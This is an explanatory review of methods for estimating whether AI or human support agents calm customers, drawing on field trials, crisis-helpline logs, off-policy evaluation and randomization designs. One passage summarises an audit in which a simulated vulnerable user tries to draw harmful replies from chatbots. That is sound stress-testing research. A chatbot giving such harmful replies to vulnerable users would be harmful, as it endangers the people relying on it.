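Customers' first messages can be used to test whether there was a change in which customers reached which agents. A customer writes the first message before the agent replies, so the assistant could have influenced it only through the queue. If first messages became more positive for agents with the assistant but not for agents still waiting for it, the two groups were probably no longer receiving similar customers.

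### Solving the problem or changing the tone

In this study, "the AI calmed the customer" can only mean that customers wrote more positively because their agents had access to the assistant. The estimate is a policy effect, so it includes every way access could have helped. The agent may have worded a reply more kindly or found the solution sooner. A customer whose payroll software works again no longer has that reason to be angry, however the agent spoke to them.

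An increase in solved problems can explain only a small part of the change in tone. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points (interval about −0.4 to +3.0). If each extra solution moved a customer from −1 to +1, the largest change the sentiment scale allows, three extra solutions per 100 chats would raise average sentiment by 0.06, a third of the observed 0.18. This limit is rough, because the company's subcontractors did not record resolutions for all agents and the team-based check found a larger increase. Still, most of the improvement probably came from chats that would have had the same outcome without the assistant.

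The assistant shortened the average chat by 3.7 minutes, which left customers less time to lose patience. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized trial of a different assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests that such tools also reduce customers' work. Agents with the assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, while customers had to send fewer pictures. Repeated requests for screenshots can annoy customers even when the agent is polite.

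The evidence for kinder wording is less clear. The average sentiment of the agents' own messages was already about 0.90 and rose by only 0.02 points, but a positivity score may not distinguish a sympathetic reply from a merely cheerful one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that agents' English became easier to understand and more like a native speaker's, which could have prevented some frustration without making the messages more positive.

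Agents also learned from the assistant. During technical outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it. If a reply written during an outage calms a customer, the assistant may deserve some of the credit even though it did not suggest the reply.

Resolving more problems could account for more of the effect on manager requests. Per 100 chats, there were 0.9 fewer requests and 1.3 more resolved problems. If two-thirds of the customers behind that increase would have asked for a manager had their problems not been resolved, the increase alone would explain the whole decline in requests.

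Comparing only chats in which the agent solved the problem does not isolate the effect of tone, because the assistant affects which problems agents solve. Suppose that out of 100 problems, agents without the assistant solve 80 easy ones, and agents with it solve the same 80 plus 10 hard ones. Customers finish with an anger score of 2 after an easy problem and 4 after a hard one. Among solved chats, the average is 2.0 without the assistant and 2.2 with it, so the assistant appears to make customers slightly angrier, even though it made nobody angrier and helped agents solve ten more problems.

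A better approach would be to randomly give some agents only the assistant's suggested wording and others only its links to technical documents. The company could then compare customers' tone in the two groups to see how much each feature achieves by itself, although suggested wording can also contain a solution.

The value of a good manner may also depend on whether the problem gets solved. In experiments described in the American Marketing Association's *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021), customers whose problem went unsolved thought less of the company if its chatbot was humanlike, but the chatbot's manner made no difference when it solved the problem. These experiments predate today's chatbots and measured opinions of the company rather than anger, but they suggest that warmth may not make up for an unsolved problem.

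### When the AI answers the customer itself

With Brynjolfsson and colleagues' assistant, a human always replied to the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in which an AI system handled some chats itself. Alibaba, which employs one of the paper's authors, ran the experiment in August 2024. It randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the AI on routine chats and take over when necessary, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves.

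On the routine chats, the AI reduced customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale (0.19 to 0.64). The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the interval included zero (−0.6 to +5.2). This increase was statistically significant when analyzed by the hour instead of by the day. So the AI clearly left customers less satisfied, and it may also have solved slightly fewer problems.

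The supervisors' other chats, which did not involve the AI, received ratings 0.09 points higher than the control workers' chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the supervisors could give these customers more attention. If the researchers had compared the AI's chats with those chats, they would have overstated the harm by about 0.09 points.

In 954 of the chats the AI handled, monitoring software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer and called in the supervisor. Ratings for these chats were 0.93 points lower than for similar chats handled entirely by people, and the share of customers who came back was 6 percentage points higher. Supervisors also wrote fewer messages after taking over these chats than after taking over because of a technical problem with the AI. Wang and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to rescue a chat once frustration has built up.

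That may be true, but the comparison is not randomized. The researchers matched each chat to one in the control group using twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker. They could not identify which control customers would have become frustrated with the AI, so they compared people selected for being upset with a broader group. Some of the 954 would have been upset with a human too and given low ratings anyway. The true effect on the 954 could be much smaller than 0.93 points.

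The chats that the AI finished alone are better evidence of its manner. Neither the software nor the supervisor had stepped in, so this selection should have favoured the AI. Customers still rated these 3,874 chats 0.86 points lower than similar human chats, although they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in communication style. Customers may also have marked the AI down simply for being an AI, which Alibaba could test by varying the label, as Li and Shih did.

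## Crisis counsellors whose callers were not all alike

Many organisations have only logs of past conversations to learn from, not a randomized trial or a staggered rollout. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) worked out what can be learned from such logs about who is good at helping distressed people. They studied human counsellors at Crisis Text Line, a free text-message service for people in a mental health crisis. Some habits that went with good outcomes, such as a positive tone, no longer appeared beneficial once the researchers accounted for differences among the people the counsellors had talked to.

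### Two imperfect signs of calm

Crisis Text Line calls the people who contact it texters. Its volunteers complete 30 hours of training and aim in each conversation to guide the texter towards a calmer state, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020). The study of tendencies covers the first 80 conversations of each of the 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least that many, about a third of all counsellors.

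After each conversation, the service asked texters whether it had been helpful. Texters rated only 29 percent of conversations, and 87 percent of those ratings were positive. Because we don't know what the other texters thought, the share of conversations that were helpful could be anywhere from 25 to 96 percent. Counsellors who received more ratings did not receive noticeably better ones, so the missing ratings probably did not bias comparisons between counsellors much.

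The other outcome was proper closure, meaning that the texter stayed until the conversation ended. It occurred in 72 percent of conversations. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, explain that counsellors follow a standard protocol when a texter stops answering, so researchers can detect a disappearance from phrases such as "haven't heard from you" in the counsellor's last message. Neither outcome measures calming directly, because a texter can be grateful and still distressed, or can disappear because their phone battery died.

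### Selection bias

Zhang and colleagues ask whether a conversation would have gone better if the service had given it to counsellor J instead of counsellor K. They call a counsellor's habit, such as writing long messages, a tendency. If J and K have tendencies τ_J and τ_K, and Y is the outcome, the effect of choosing J over K is

E[Y | τ_J] − E[Y | τ_K],

where E stands for an average over the same set of texters. This is a policy effect, since it concerns who handles the whole conversation.

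The obvious estimate is J's average outcome minus K's. But J's average comes only from the texters assigned to J, which we can write as A = J, and K's only from those assigned to K. Adding and subtracting the average that someone with K's tendency would have achieved with J's texters splits the observed difference in two:

E[Y | τ_J, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = K]
= (E[Y | τ_J, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = J])
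+ (E[Y | τ_K, A = J] − E[Y | τ_K, A = K]).

The middle line is the effect we want, because only the counsellor changes. The bottom line is selection bias, because the texters differ while the tendency stays the same.

Suppose J works nights and closes 78 percent of her conversations, while K works afternoons and closes 68 percent. If K would have closed 75 percent of J's conversations, J accounts for only 3 of the 10 points between them, and the hour accounts for the other 7. The real figures suggest that the hour matters. Texters stayed to the end in 75 percent of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. but in only 68 percent between noon and 6 p.m. The share of conversations involving suicidal thoughts also varied from 22 to 28 percent during the day.

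### Interactional bias

Another bias would remain even if texters were assigned to counsellors at random, because a counsellor's behaviour is partly a reaction to the texter. For example, counsellors say "you're welcome" to people who have just thanked them, so the phrase will be most common in conversations that went well, but encouraging counsellors to say it more often would not help texters.

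The derivation has the same form as before. Let B_J and B_K be the behaviour observed in each counsellor's past conversations, from which the analyst has to infer their tendencies. Then

E[Y | τ_J, B_J] − E[Y | τ_K, B_K]
= (E[Y | τ_J, B_J] − E[Y | τ_K, B_J])
+ (E[Y | τ_K, B_J] − E[Y | τ_K, B_K]).

The bottom line, interactional bias, compares two sets of conversations held by a counsellor with K's tendency, those that led her to behave as J did and those that led her to behave as K did. Her tendency is the same in both, so the difference comes from the texters.

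Collecting more conversations per counsellor does not necessarily remove a misleading correlation between a phrase and ratings. If all counsellors were equally skilled and said "you're welcome" whenever a texter thanked them and never otherwise, some would still meet more grateful texters by chance, so they would say the phrase more often and get better ratings. With ten times as many conversations each, these chance differences would shrink, but they would shrink in the same proportion for the phrase and the ratings. The correlation across counsellors would therefore stay exactly as strong as it is across single conversations.

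### Matching shifts and splitting conversations

To deal with selection bias, Zhang and colleagues used the way the service assigned texters. Counsellors chose their shifts, but within a shift, the service assigned texters to them at random. The researchers therefore compared counsellors only with others who had worked the same shift, which they defined as the same six-hour block on the same day of the week within a three-month period. For a given shift *s*,

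E[Y | τ_K, A = J, S = s] = E[Y | τ_K, A = K, S = s],

and the selection bias is zero.

Analysts often match conversations on topic or other visible features to make them comparable, as Wang and colleagues did for frustrated Taobao customers. This kind of matching leaves out anything that is not in the log, including the counterpart's state of mind. Matching on shift does not need this information because, within a shift, nothing about the texter affects which counsellor they get.

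To remove interactional bias, the researchers measured each counsellor's behaviour in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones. A grateful texter in conversation 12 raises the counsellor's count of "you're welcome" but doesn't affect the rating of conversation 13. If counsellors who use the phrase more in one half get better ratings in the other, the explanation must be something that lasts from one conversation to the next.

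Splitting a counsellor's conversations into two halves does not remove selection bias, because a counsellor who always works nights meets night-time texters in both halves. Matching counsellors by shift addresses this bias but does not account for thanks that prompt a "you're welcome", so the full method needs both. For each pair of counsellors with a shift in common, Zhang and colleagues compared outcomes in the odd-numbered conversations of that shift, then checked whether the counsellor with better outcomes had shown more of the behaviour in even-numbered conversations.

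### What happened to the correlations

When the researchers compared single conversations, every behaviour they examined this way was associated with both outcomes. The table shows the most informative cases, from this comparison through to the full method.

| Counsellor's tendency | Before the corrections | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | More positive in conversations with good ratings | Little reason to expect a benefit for ratings or closure |
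| Long conversations | Closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages, abandoned ones 20.0 | No significant effect on closure |
| Long messages | Linked to good outcomes | Still promising for ratings |
| Echoing the texter's words | Linked to good outcomes | Still promising for ratings |

The correlation between conversation length and closure is the easiest to explain, because a texter who abandons a conversation cuts it short. Most of the correlation disappeared when Zhang and colleagues measured length and closure in different conversations, and the rest was not significant after they matched shifts.

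They suggest positive tone may reflect texters who were easier to help from the start. An AI company that scores its transcripts for warmth could be misled in the same way.

But the corrected result is weak evidence that tone makes no difference. Half of a counsellor's 80 conversations yields only about 12 ratings, so chance moves their share of positive ratings by around 10 points either way. If counsellors' true shares have a standard deviation of only 5 points, a true correlation of 0.3 between those shares and some tendency of the counsellors would show up as roughly 0.14. Part of the drop from the uncorrected correlations is therefore due to noise. The links with message length and echoing that remain after the correction are more impressive because they are detectable despite this noise.

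Zhang and colleagues also warn against turning these links into advice. Counsellors who write long messages may be more eloquent, and texters may appreciate the eloquence rather than the length. Telling every counsellor to write more might then achieve nothing, even if ratings could be raised by giving more conversations to those who already do.

### How well tendencies predict outcomes

The researchers then tried to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would get the higher share of good outcomes. They measured tendencies in each counsellor's first 40 conversations and outcomes in the next 40. For ratings, the prediction was right 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For closure, it was right 50.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

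The figure for ratings is better than it looks. Suppose one counsellor truly satisfies 90 percent of texters and another 84 percent, and each receives three ratings on a shift. Even someone who knew both percentages would correctly predict which counsellor got the better ratings only about 65 percent of the time, leaving ties aside. Counsellors' past ratings predicted their future ratings less well than their tendencies did (53.1 percent), probably because there were so few past ratings.

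Zhang and colleagues also simulated giving every conversation on a shift to the counsellors with the best predicted ratings. When they chose the top quarter of counsellors, the share of good ratings rose on 74 percent of shifts. The same approach did not significantly improve closure. The simulation unrealistically assumes that these volunteers could take on several times their normal load without tiring or becoming less attentive.

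*Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same service, gives a better idea of how much depends on the counsellor. A language model rated how well each conversation ended on a scale of 1 to 5, giving higher scores when texters seemed supported and calmer. The study compared each counsellor's average over 25 even-numbered conversations with their average over 25 odd-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.45, against 0.009 when the two averages came from different counsellors.

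Some counsellors get consistently better results, but this accounts for very little of what happens in any one conversation. If averages over 25 conversations correlate at 0.45, two single conversations by the same counsellor should correlate at only about 0.03. Roughly 3 percent of the variation in how conversations end is associated with the counsellor, and the rest comes from the texter, the circumstances and chance. Even the 3 percent may be too high, because Nguyen and colleagues treated assignment as random without matching shifts, and counsellors who always work nights would look consistent because of their shift.

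Counselling could still have a large effect. If every counsellor calmed every texter by the same amount, however large, the counsellor would account for none of the variation. Everyone in these logs had a conversation, so the counsellors, like Li and Shih's four chatbots, can be compared only with one another.

### Exceptions to the assumptions

Assignment within a shift was not perfectly random, because the service gave priority to texters who were clearly suicidal. If some counsellors were more often free when these texters arrived, they would have had harder conversations than colleagues on the same shift.

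Experienced counsellors could also handle several conversations at once, which is a problem for the odd-even split. If conversations 12 and 13 overlap, a texter in danger in one may make the counsellor brief and slow in both, so the two halves are no longer independent. The predictions are less affected, since few of a counsellor's first 40 conversations will overlap with the next 40. The ratings could still be predicted better than by chance, which suggests that overlapping conversations do not explain the whole link.

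### Logs from a single AI system

A company that uses only one AI system is like a helpline with only one counsellor, because it has no other system to compare with. It can see that some of the AI's replies were warm and others curt. But if the AI always responds to the same message in the same way, every difference between its replies comes from what customers wrote.

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves that this question sometimes cannot be answered from logs at all. To adapt its example to customer service, suppose half the parcel company's customers have a billing dispute and half have forgotten a password. The AI always apologises to the billing customers, who all calm down, and always gives an explanation to the password customers, who never do. The company wants to know what would happen if it swapped the replies.

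| Customer | Logged reply | Logged result | Swapped reply, first possibility | Swapped reply, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing dispute | Apology | Calm | Not calm | Calm |
| Forgotten password | Explanation | Not calm | Not calm | Calm |

The log is consistent with both possibilities, even though swapping the replies would calm nobody under the first and everybody under the second. More chats logged the same way would not help. The AI already used both replies equally often, and that is not enough either. The same kind of customer has to receive different replies.

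This requirement is called overlap. As *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) defines it for text written by language models, the old policy μ must have some chance of producing any reply *a* that the new policy π might give in context *x*:

μ(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a deployed model gives somewhat different replies to the same message. Analysts can use this variation to evaluate a new model by giving more weight to the replies it would favour. If the old model apologised to 1 percent of furious customers and the new one would apologise to all of them, each logged apology counts 100 times. The estimate is correct on average, but out of 10,000 furious customers, it depends entirely on the 100 who got an apology. If the old model never apologised, there are no apologies to weight, and *Off-policy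 Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

### Random routing between versions

A company can create the missing comparison by running two or more versions of its AI at the same time and randomly assigning each customer to one, just as callers were randomly assigned to counsellors within a shift. Only the assignment has to be random, so there is no need to restrict how each version responds. Switching versions in January would not be equivalent, because customers in January may be angrier than those in December.

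Langford and colleagues show that random routing also lets a company evaluate combinations of versions that nobody has deployed. Suppose version A calms 40 percent of billing customers and 80 percent of password customers, while version B calms 60 and 70 percent. If the groups are the same size, A calms 60 percent overall and B calms 65 percent. Sending billing customers to B and password customers to A would calm 70 percent, and the company can calculate this from the existing log.

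Letting customers choose their version brings selection bias back. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of readers who like concise writing, choose a model known for it and then rate it highly. The researchers prove that a small randomized experiment, combined with a simulator that reruns each model on stored requests, can recover each model's true value. The large log of users' own choices makes the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. Their proof applies to single replies. In a longer conversation, the customer's next message depends on the AI's last reply and on the customer's temper, which the log doesn't record. Rerunning another model on the stored messages therefore would not show how the conversation would have gone.

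*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Meta randomly gave users of its chatbot one of three versions. Two of the versions had been trained to earn more heart reactions, and they did, by 9.7 and 28 percent. Users' temperament cannot explain the difference. The increase is small in absolute terms, since people give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, and hearts do not measure calm.

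A company can route customers at random and still measure the wrong thing. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of two versions of a customer support assistant on about 2,700 users. With the newer version, replies offering to connect the customer to a human fell from 9.56 to 2.49 percent of all replies. The rate at which customers were actually handed over to a human hardly changed, from 8.56 to 8.20 percent. A company that took these offers as a sign of angry customers would conclude that the new version was much more calming, when the main change was in how the assistant spoke.

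A single project can also use logs and experiments for different purposes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines an analysis of more than 3 million conversations with a 28-day randomized trial of 981 people, who used differently configured models. The conversations show how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life, and the trial can test whether the configuration affects them.

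With only two versions, a company cannot tell which of their tendencies matters. If version B writes longer messages, sounds warmer and replies faster than version A, any of these could be why its customers end up calmer. Zhang and colleagues could compare thousands of counsellors with different mixtures of habits. A company could produce its own mixtures by randomly giving the same model one of four instructions: brief and neutral, brief and warm, long and neutral, or long and warm. It would compare customers by the instruction the AI received, not by how warm the transcript turned out, so a friendly customer could not make warmth look effective. This would identify the effect of an instruction over a whole conversation, but not the effect of any single message, for the reason Fresh and Shin give.

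## Which message deserves the credit

Suppose the parcel company measures the customer's anger four times during a chat. She starts at 8. The AI apologises for the delay, and she stays at 8. It asks for her order number, and she drops to 7. It thanks her for her patience and wishes her a pleasant evening, and she finishes at 4. If the company credits each message with the change that follows it, the apology gets nothing, the question gets one point and the closing message gets three.

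Her four readings fit more than one explanation. For three of them, the table shows where she would have finished if the AI had replaced one message with a neutral one, such as "One moment, please", and then carried on.

| Message replaced | The apology worked slowly | The courtesy worked at once | She cooled off by herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Apology | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Question | 5 | 5 | 4 |
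| Courtesy | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The company's rule gives the right answer only in the middle column. In the first column, the apology lowered her final anger by three points and the courtesy did nothing. She may have needed a minute to believe the apology, or the apology may have made her willing to cooperate when the question came. The rule favours the AI's last message because earlier messages have had time to work by then. An AI may also offer courtesies only to customers who have already calmed down. This interactional bias made "you're welcome" look helpful among crisis counsellors. Turn-by-turn rewards in training can go wrong in the same way.

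The effects of the messages need not add up to four points either. Suppose the courtesy sounds sincere only after an apology. Replacing either the apology or the courtesy would then leave her at 7, so each has an effect of three points. With one point for the question, the effects total seven points, but the fall was only four. Each message has a definite effect, but the company can't treat those effects as shares of the fall.

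### A rude chatbot that some people tame

Random assignment does not settle such questions, as an example from Fresh and Shin shows. A researcher randomly assigns people to a rude or a civil chatbot and measures their attitudes to democratic institutions. Among those given the rude chatbot, a therapist calms it and a troll provokes it further. Suppose instead that the researcher measures anger, and that half the participants resemble the therapist and half the troll.

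| | Civil bot | Uncivil bot |
|---|---|---|
| People like the therapist | Civil chat, final anger 3 | Civil chat after a rude start, final anger 3 |
| People like the troll | Civil chat, final anger 6 | Hostile chat, final anger 7 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The uncivil bot leaves people half a point angrier on average. Random assignment identifies this figure, but not the effect of the hostility that actually occurred. Among the uncivil bot's users, people in hostile chats finish with an anger score of 7 and people in civil ones with a score of 3, but most of this four-point gap comes from temperament. The trolls finish three points above the therapists even with the civil bot, when nobody has a hostile chat, and hostility itself adds one point to the trolls' anger.

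Under further assumptions, the researcher can recover that one-point effect without knowing who is a troll. The uncivil bot raised the share of hostile chats from zero to one half and raised average anger by 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by one half gives 1.0, the effect of hostility on the people whose chats the bot turned hostile. Fresh and Shin describe this as using assignment as an instrument for a feature of the conversation.

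The division works only if the choice of bot affects anger through hostility alone. Suppose the rude opening left the therapists' anger at 3.4 instead of 3, even though their chats soon became civil. The difference between the bots would rise to 0.7 points and the estimated effect of hostility to 1.4, although hostility still raised the trolls' anger by only one point. The method also assumes that the uncivil bot never makes a chat more civil than it would otherwise have been. Some people might respond to rudeness by being especially friendly, which would break that assumption.

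### Seven questions about calming

Fresh and Shin distinguish several effects that researchers tend to run together. The table restates seven of them as questions about calming.

| Effect | Question | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do people end calmer if we assign them to one bot rather than another? | Assignment is random, each condition is well defined, everyone could get either, and one person's assignment does not affect another's outcome |
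| Opening message | Do people end calmer if the chat opens with an apology rather than a question? | The same, applied to the opening message |
| Policy | Do people end calmer if we deploy one system rather than another? | The same, and each system behaves consistently from one person to the next |
| Message, given the history | With the chat so far held fixed, would an apology now leave her calmer than an explanation? | Given the history, the reply is as good as random, either reply could occur, and the same reply amounts to the same treatment |
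| Whole conversation | Would she have ended calmer after that conversation than after this one? | Which conversation a person has is as good as random |
| Feature | Does warmth in a conversation calm people? | Warmth varies independently of everything else in the conversation that affects calm |
| Dosage | Do five warm messages calm people more than one? | The same, applied to the total amount of warmth |

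An experimenter can arrange most of the conditions needed to estimate the first three effects. Estimating policy effects takes some extra care if the AI learns while it is working with customers. If it discovers on Monday that offering a refund calms people, Tuesday's customers will face a different policy, even if it is still called by the same name, and their outcomes will depend on what happened to Monday's customers.

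For a message, the effect of reply *a* compared with reply *a′*, after history *h*, is

E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′) | H = h],

where Y is the customer's final anger. Ordinary chats rarely provide this comparison, because customers who receive different replies have usually said different things beforehand.

Fresh and Shin doubt that controlling for the recorded history would solve the problem, since the record may leave out a person's beliefs or temper. This concern is serious for human agents, who may pick up on a tone of voice that no transcript contains, but less serious for an AI that receives only text. If we hold the entire text fixed, any remaining variation in that AI's reply comes from the random way it chooses words. The concern also applies if the AI sees account data that the analyst lacks, or if the analyst replaces the transcript with a summary such as "angry, billing dispute".

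With a text-only AI, the shortage of comparable cases is a bigger obstacle. After a few exchanges, almost every transcript is unique, so the analyst won't find two customers with the same history who got different replies. The AI may also apologise to every furious customer, which leaves no furious customers without an apology for comparison.

The same words can also be a different treatment in a different chat. "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of brush-offs. Averaging the sentence's effect across chats would combine these two cases.

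Whole conversations are harder still, because the counterpart writes half of each one. Features of a conversation also tend to occur together, since a warm reply is often longer and more detailed than a curt one. Counting warm messages does not separate the effect of warmth from that of length or detail. It may even make warmth look harmful, since customers who keep complaining receive more apologies. More warmth may not always be better, either. Fresh and Shin suggest that empathy could build trust up to a point and then start to seem forced.

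### Randomizing one reply

To identify the effect of a single message, Fresh and Shin propose randomizing within the conversation. The parcel company could choose a turn, such as the AI's first reply to anyone whose anger is at 7 or above. The AI would draft both an apology and a neutral acknowledgement, and software would send one at random. The AI would then continue as usual. The company would compare the final anger of everyone sent an apology with that of everyone sent an acknowledgement, including people who left early.

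Because a coin flip chooses the AI's reply at that turn, the choice doesn't depend on the customer's temper. Later messages can differ between the groups, but only because of the coin flip, so their effect on the customer's anger is part of the effect of that reply. If the apology makes the customer cooperative, and her cooperation helps the AI find the parcel, the apology gets credit for the calm that follows.

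When the company measures anger also matters. If the apology works slowly, as in the first column of the opening table, the next reading shows no effect and the last shows an effect of three points. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) deals with long-term effects like this in micro-randomized trials, which randomize a treatment repeatedly for the same person. In one such trial, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), researchers randomly chose which of five systems would provide each participant's daily motivational message, so they could compare the systems within the same person. Messages in a chat arrive much closer together, so one message is more likely to still be having an effect when the next arrives.

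A trial of single messages may need many people. If final anger has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the company would need about 390 customers per reply for an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point effect. It could use the same customers to test the question and the courtesy by randomizing those too, but the apology's average effect could then depend on how often the other messages appear. Suppose again that the apology and the courtesy work only together. If half the chats end with the courtesy, the apology lowers anger by three points in those chats and by nothing in the rest, so its average effect is 1.5 points instead of the three it would be if every chat ended with the courtesy.

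Randomizing a reply at one point in a chat gives little information about its effect at other points. An apology that helps people at 7 or above might be pointless for people at 3. To look for such differences, Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by a feature such as emotional tone, estimating the effect within each group, and then averaging if a single figure is useful. That average depends on the mix of customers. Suppose an apology lowers final anger by 2 points for furious customers, by 0.5 for annoyed ones and by nothing for calm ones. A company whose customers are 50 percent furious, 30 percent annoyed and 20 percent calm will find an average effect of 1.15. One with 10, 30 and 60 percent will find 0.35, even though an apology has the same effect on each type of customer at both companies.

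The coin flip also doesn't separate the effects of a message's different features. The apology may differ from the acknowledgement by admitting fault, promising action and being longer. The trial would show that this apology works better than this acknowledgement after these histories, but not that contrition was the reason. Restricting both sides to a short menu of messages would make the same histories come up more often, so a researcher could compare more of them. But being limited to pressing buttons may itself make a furious customer angrier.

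### Running a simulated conversation twice

Branching means copying a conversation at some point, changing one message in one copy and letting both continue. A language model playing a customer can go back to the middle of a chat with no memory of what followed, which a real customer cannot do. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in an audit of nine chatbots, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.

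Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated users with a vulnerability, such as depression or mania, who wanted something potentially harmful from the chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan. An automated judge scored the chatbot's replies for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and made two copies of the conversation. They kept the reply in one copy and had Claude rewrite it in the other to be safer and to de-escalate. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued both copies for five more exchanges.

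The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite, and the difference lasted for all five exchanges. Weilnhammer and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.41 points on the ten-point scale and found no significant fading. Their estimated rate of fading was 0.03. If that is per exchange, the gap would take more than ten exchanges to close. They stopped after five, so they could not see whether it closed.

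Regression to the mean does not explain the result, because it affects both copies equally. The judge may have skewed the comparison of the next reply somewhat, because it was shown the earlier conversation and the original bad reply could have affected its score. For the comparison over five exchanges, the judge scored each exchange separately, which avoids most of this problem.

The 0.41 points measure the chatbot's behaviour, not a person's calm. A chatbot could become safer while the user stayed just as distressed, and declining to approve a risky plan might make some people angrier. The researchers could score the simulated user's messages for distress in both copies, but this would measure how Claude plays a distressed person. Clinicians rated 80 percent of the simulated user messages they reviewed as broadly plausible or genuine. This suggests that most of the messages read realistically,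 but it does not show that the simulated users calm down when real people would. Claude was also told to draw out unsafe replies, so it may have pushed both copies back towards such replies and made the rewrite look less effective.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply, making it less provocative, and had the chatbot answer both versions. This had a much larger effect than softening the chatbot's reply. Judging from the reported test statistics, the softer user message lowered the score of the chatbot's reply by about 1.7 standard deviations of the differences between copies, while the softer chatbot reply lowered the next reply's score by about 0.4. The comparison is uneven, because a new user message came between the rewritten reply and the next one. Still, it shows the mechanism behind the therapist and the troll, since a milder user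 got a milder chatbot. Someone reading ordinary transcripts could easily conclude that the chatbot's mildness had caused the user's.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a branching method called Turn Surgery, which changes one of an AI's earlier messages and regenerates its later ones but keeps the user's messages as recorded. This can show how an AI's own words affect its later answers, but it cannot measure calming because the user's replies don't change. If a customer wrote "thanks, that's kind of you" after an apology, that reply would stay in the conversation even if the researcher deleted the apology.

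### Estimating effects from threads that already exist

Some researchers try to estimate message effects without intervening. In *C³T*, Rafiuddin and Sen (2026) analysed social media threads about rumours during events such as the Sydney siege. They used a language model to tag each post for moves such as correcting a claim, giving evidence and attacking someone. They trained a second model, C³T, to predict whether each reply would be negative, neutral or positive. They then switched one tag on or off and recorded how the predictions changed for replies up to two steps further down the thread.

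| Tag switched on | Change in predicted share of negative replies, in percentage points (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| Correction | −14 (−18 to −11) |
| Evidence | −12 (−15 to −8) |
| Question or challenge | −2 (−6 to +3) |
| Attack | +24 (+19 to +28) |

Rafiuddin and Sen call these effects observational and model-based. To read them as causal, we have to assume that among posts with the same text, position, timing and history, it is random which ones contain an attack. News from outside the thread could violate this assumption. If word spreads that a hostage has died, people may post more attacks and also more negative replies, whether or not they have read the attacks.

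The assumption is also hard to reconcile with another one the method needs, that similar posts could either contain the attack or not. The tag comes from the text, so two posts with the same words will nearly always have the same tag. When C³T switches the attack tag off, the insult stays in the post. Rafiuddin and Sen acknowledge that this does not simulate rewriting or deleting the post, which could change who replies and what they say. Weilnhammer and colleagues did rewrite the message, and their users, though simulated, could respond to the new wording.

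The C³T estimates may also be inflated, because a penalty during training pushed the model to make noticeably different predictions with and without each tag that a post actually had. The penalty did not dictate whether a tag should raise or lower negativity. Rafiuddin and Sen did not repeat the estimates without the penalty or with shuffled tags, and the intervals do not account for tagging errors. The replies also come from many people, so a correction could make a thread less negative by attracting calmer participants, without calming anyone.

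C³T is also designed to identify which earlier message was most responsible for the sentiment of a reply. On threads about an event not in its training data, its choice matched the human annotators' choice 36 percent of the time. When Rafiuddin and Sen restricted it to the message directly before the reply, the match rate fell to 21.5 percent, which means the annotators traced the reply's sentiment to that message only about a fifth of the time. The annotators judged from the text, and a rumour thread has many more speakers than a customer chat. Still, their judgments give little support to a rule that always credits the most recent message.

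## What can be said about one person who calmed down

Trials estimate average effects, but a manager reading one transcript may want to know whether this particular customer would have calmed down without the AI. As Holland pointed out, nobody can observe the answer, but a trial can still put bounds on the probability that the customer would have.

Suppose the parcel company randomly assigns angry customers either to a ten-minute chat with its AI or to a ten-minute wait, and counts anyone who finishes at 4 or below as calm. Of those who chat, 70 percent end up calm, compared with 50 percent of those who wait. Our customer had the chat and finished at 4. The probability that she would have stayed angry without it is between 29 and 71 percent.

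### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. Lawyers ask the same question when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. For the parcel customer,

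PN = P(not calm without the AI | had the AI and became calm).

Let p₁ be the share of customers who calm down with the AI and p₀ the share who do so in the comparison arm. If assignment is random, Tian and Pearl show that

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁,

where a negative lower bound counts as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. Here the lower bound is 0.20/0.70, or 29 percent, and the upper bound is 0.50/0.70, or 71 percent.

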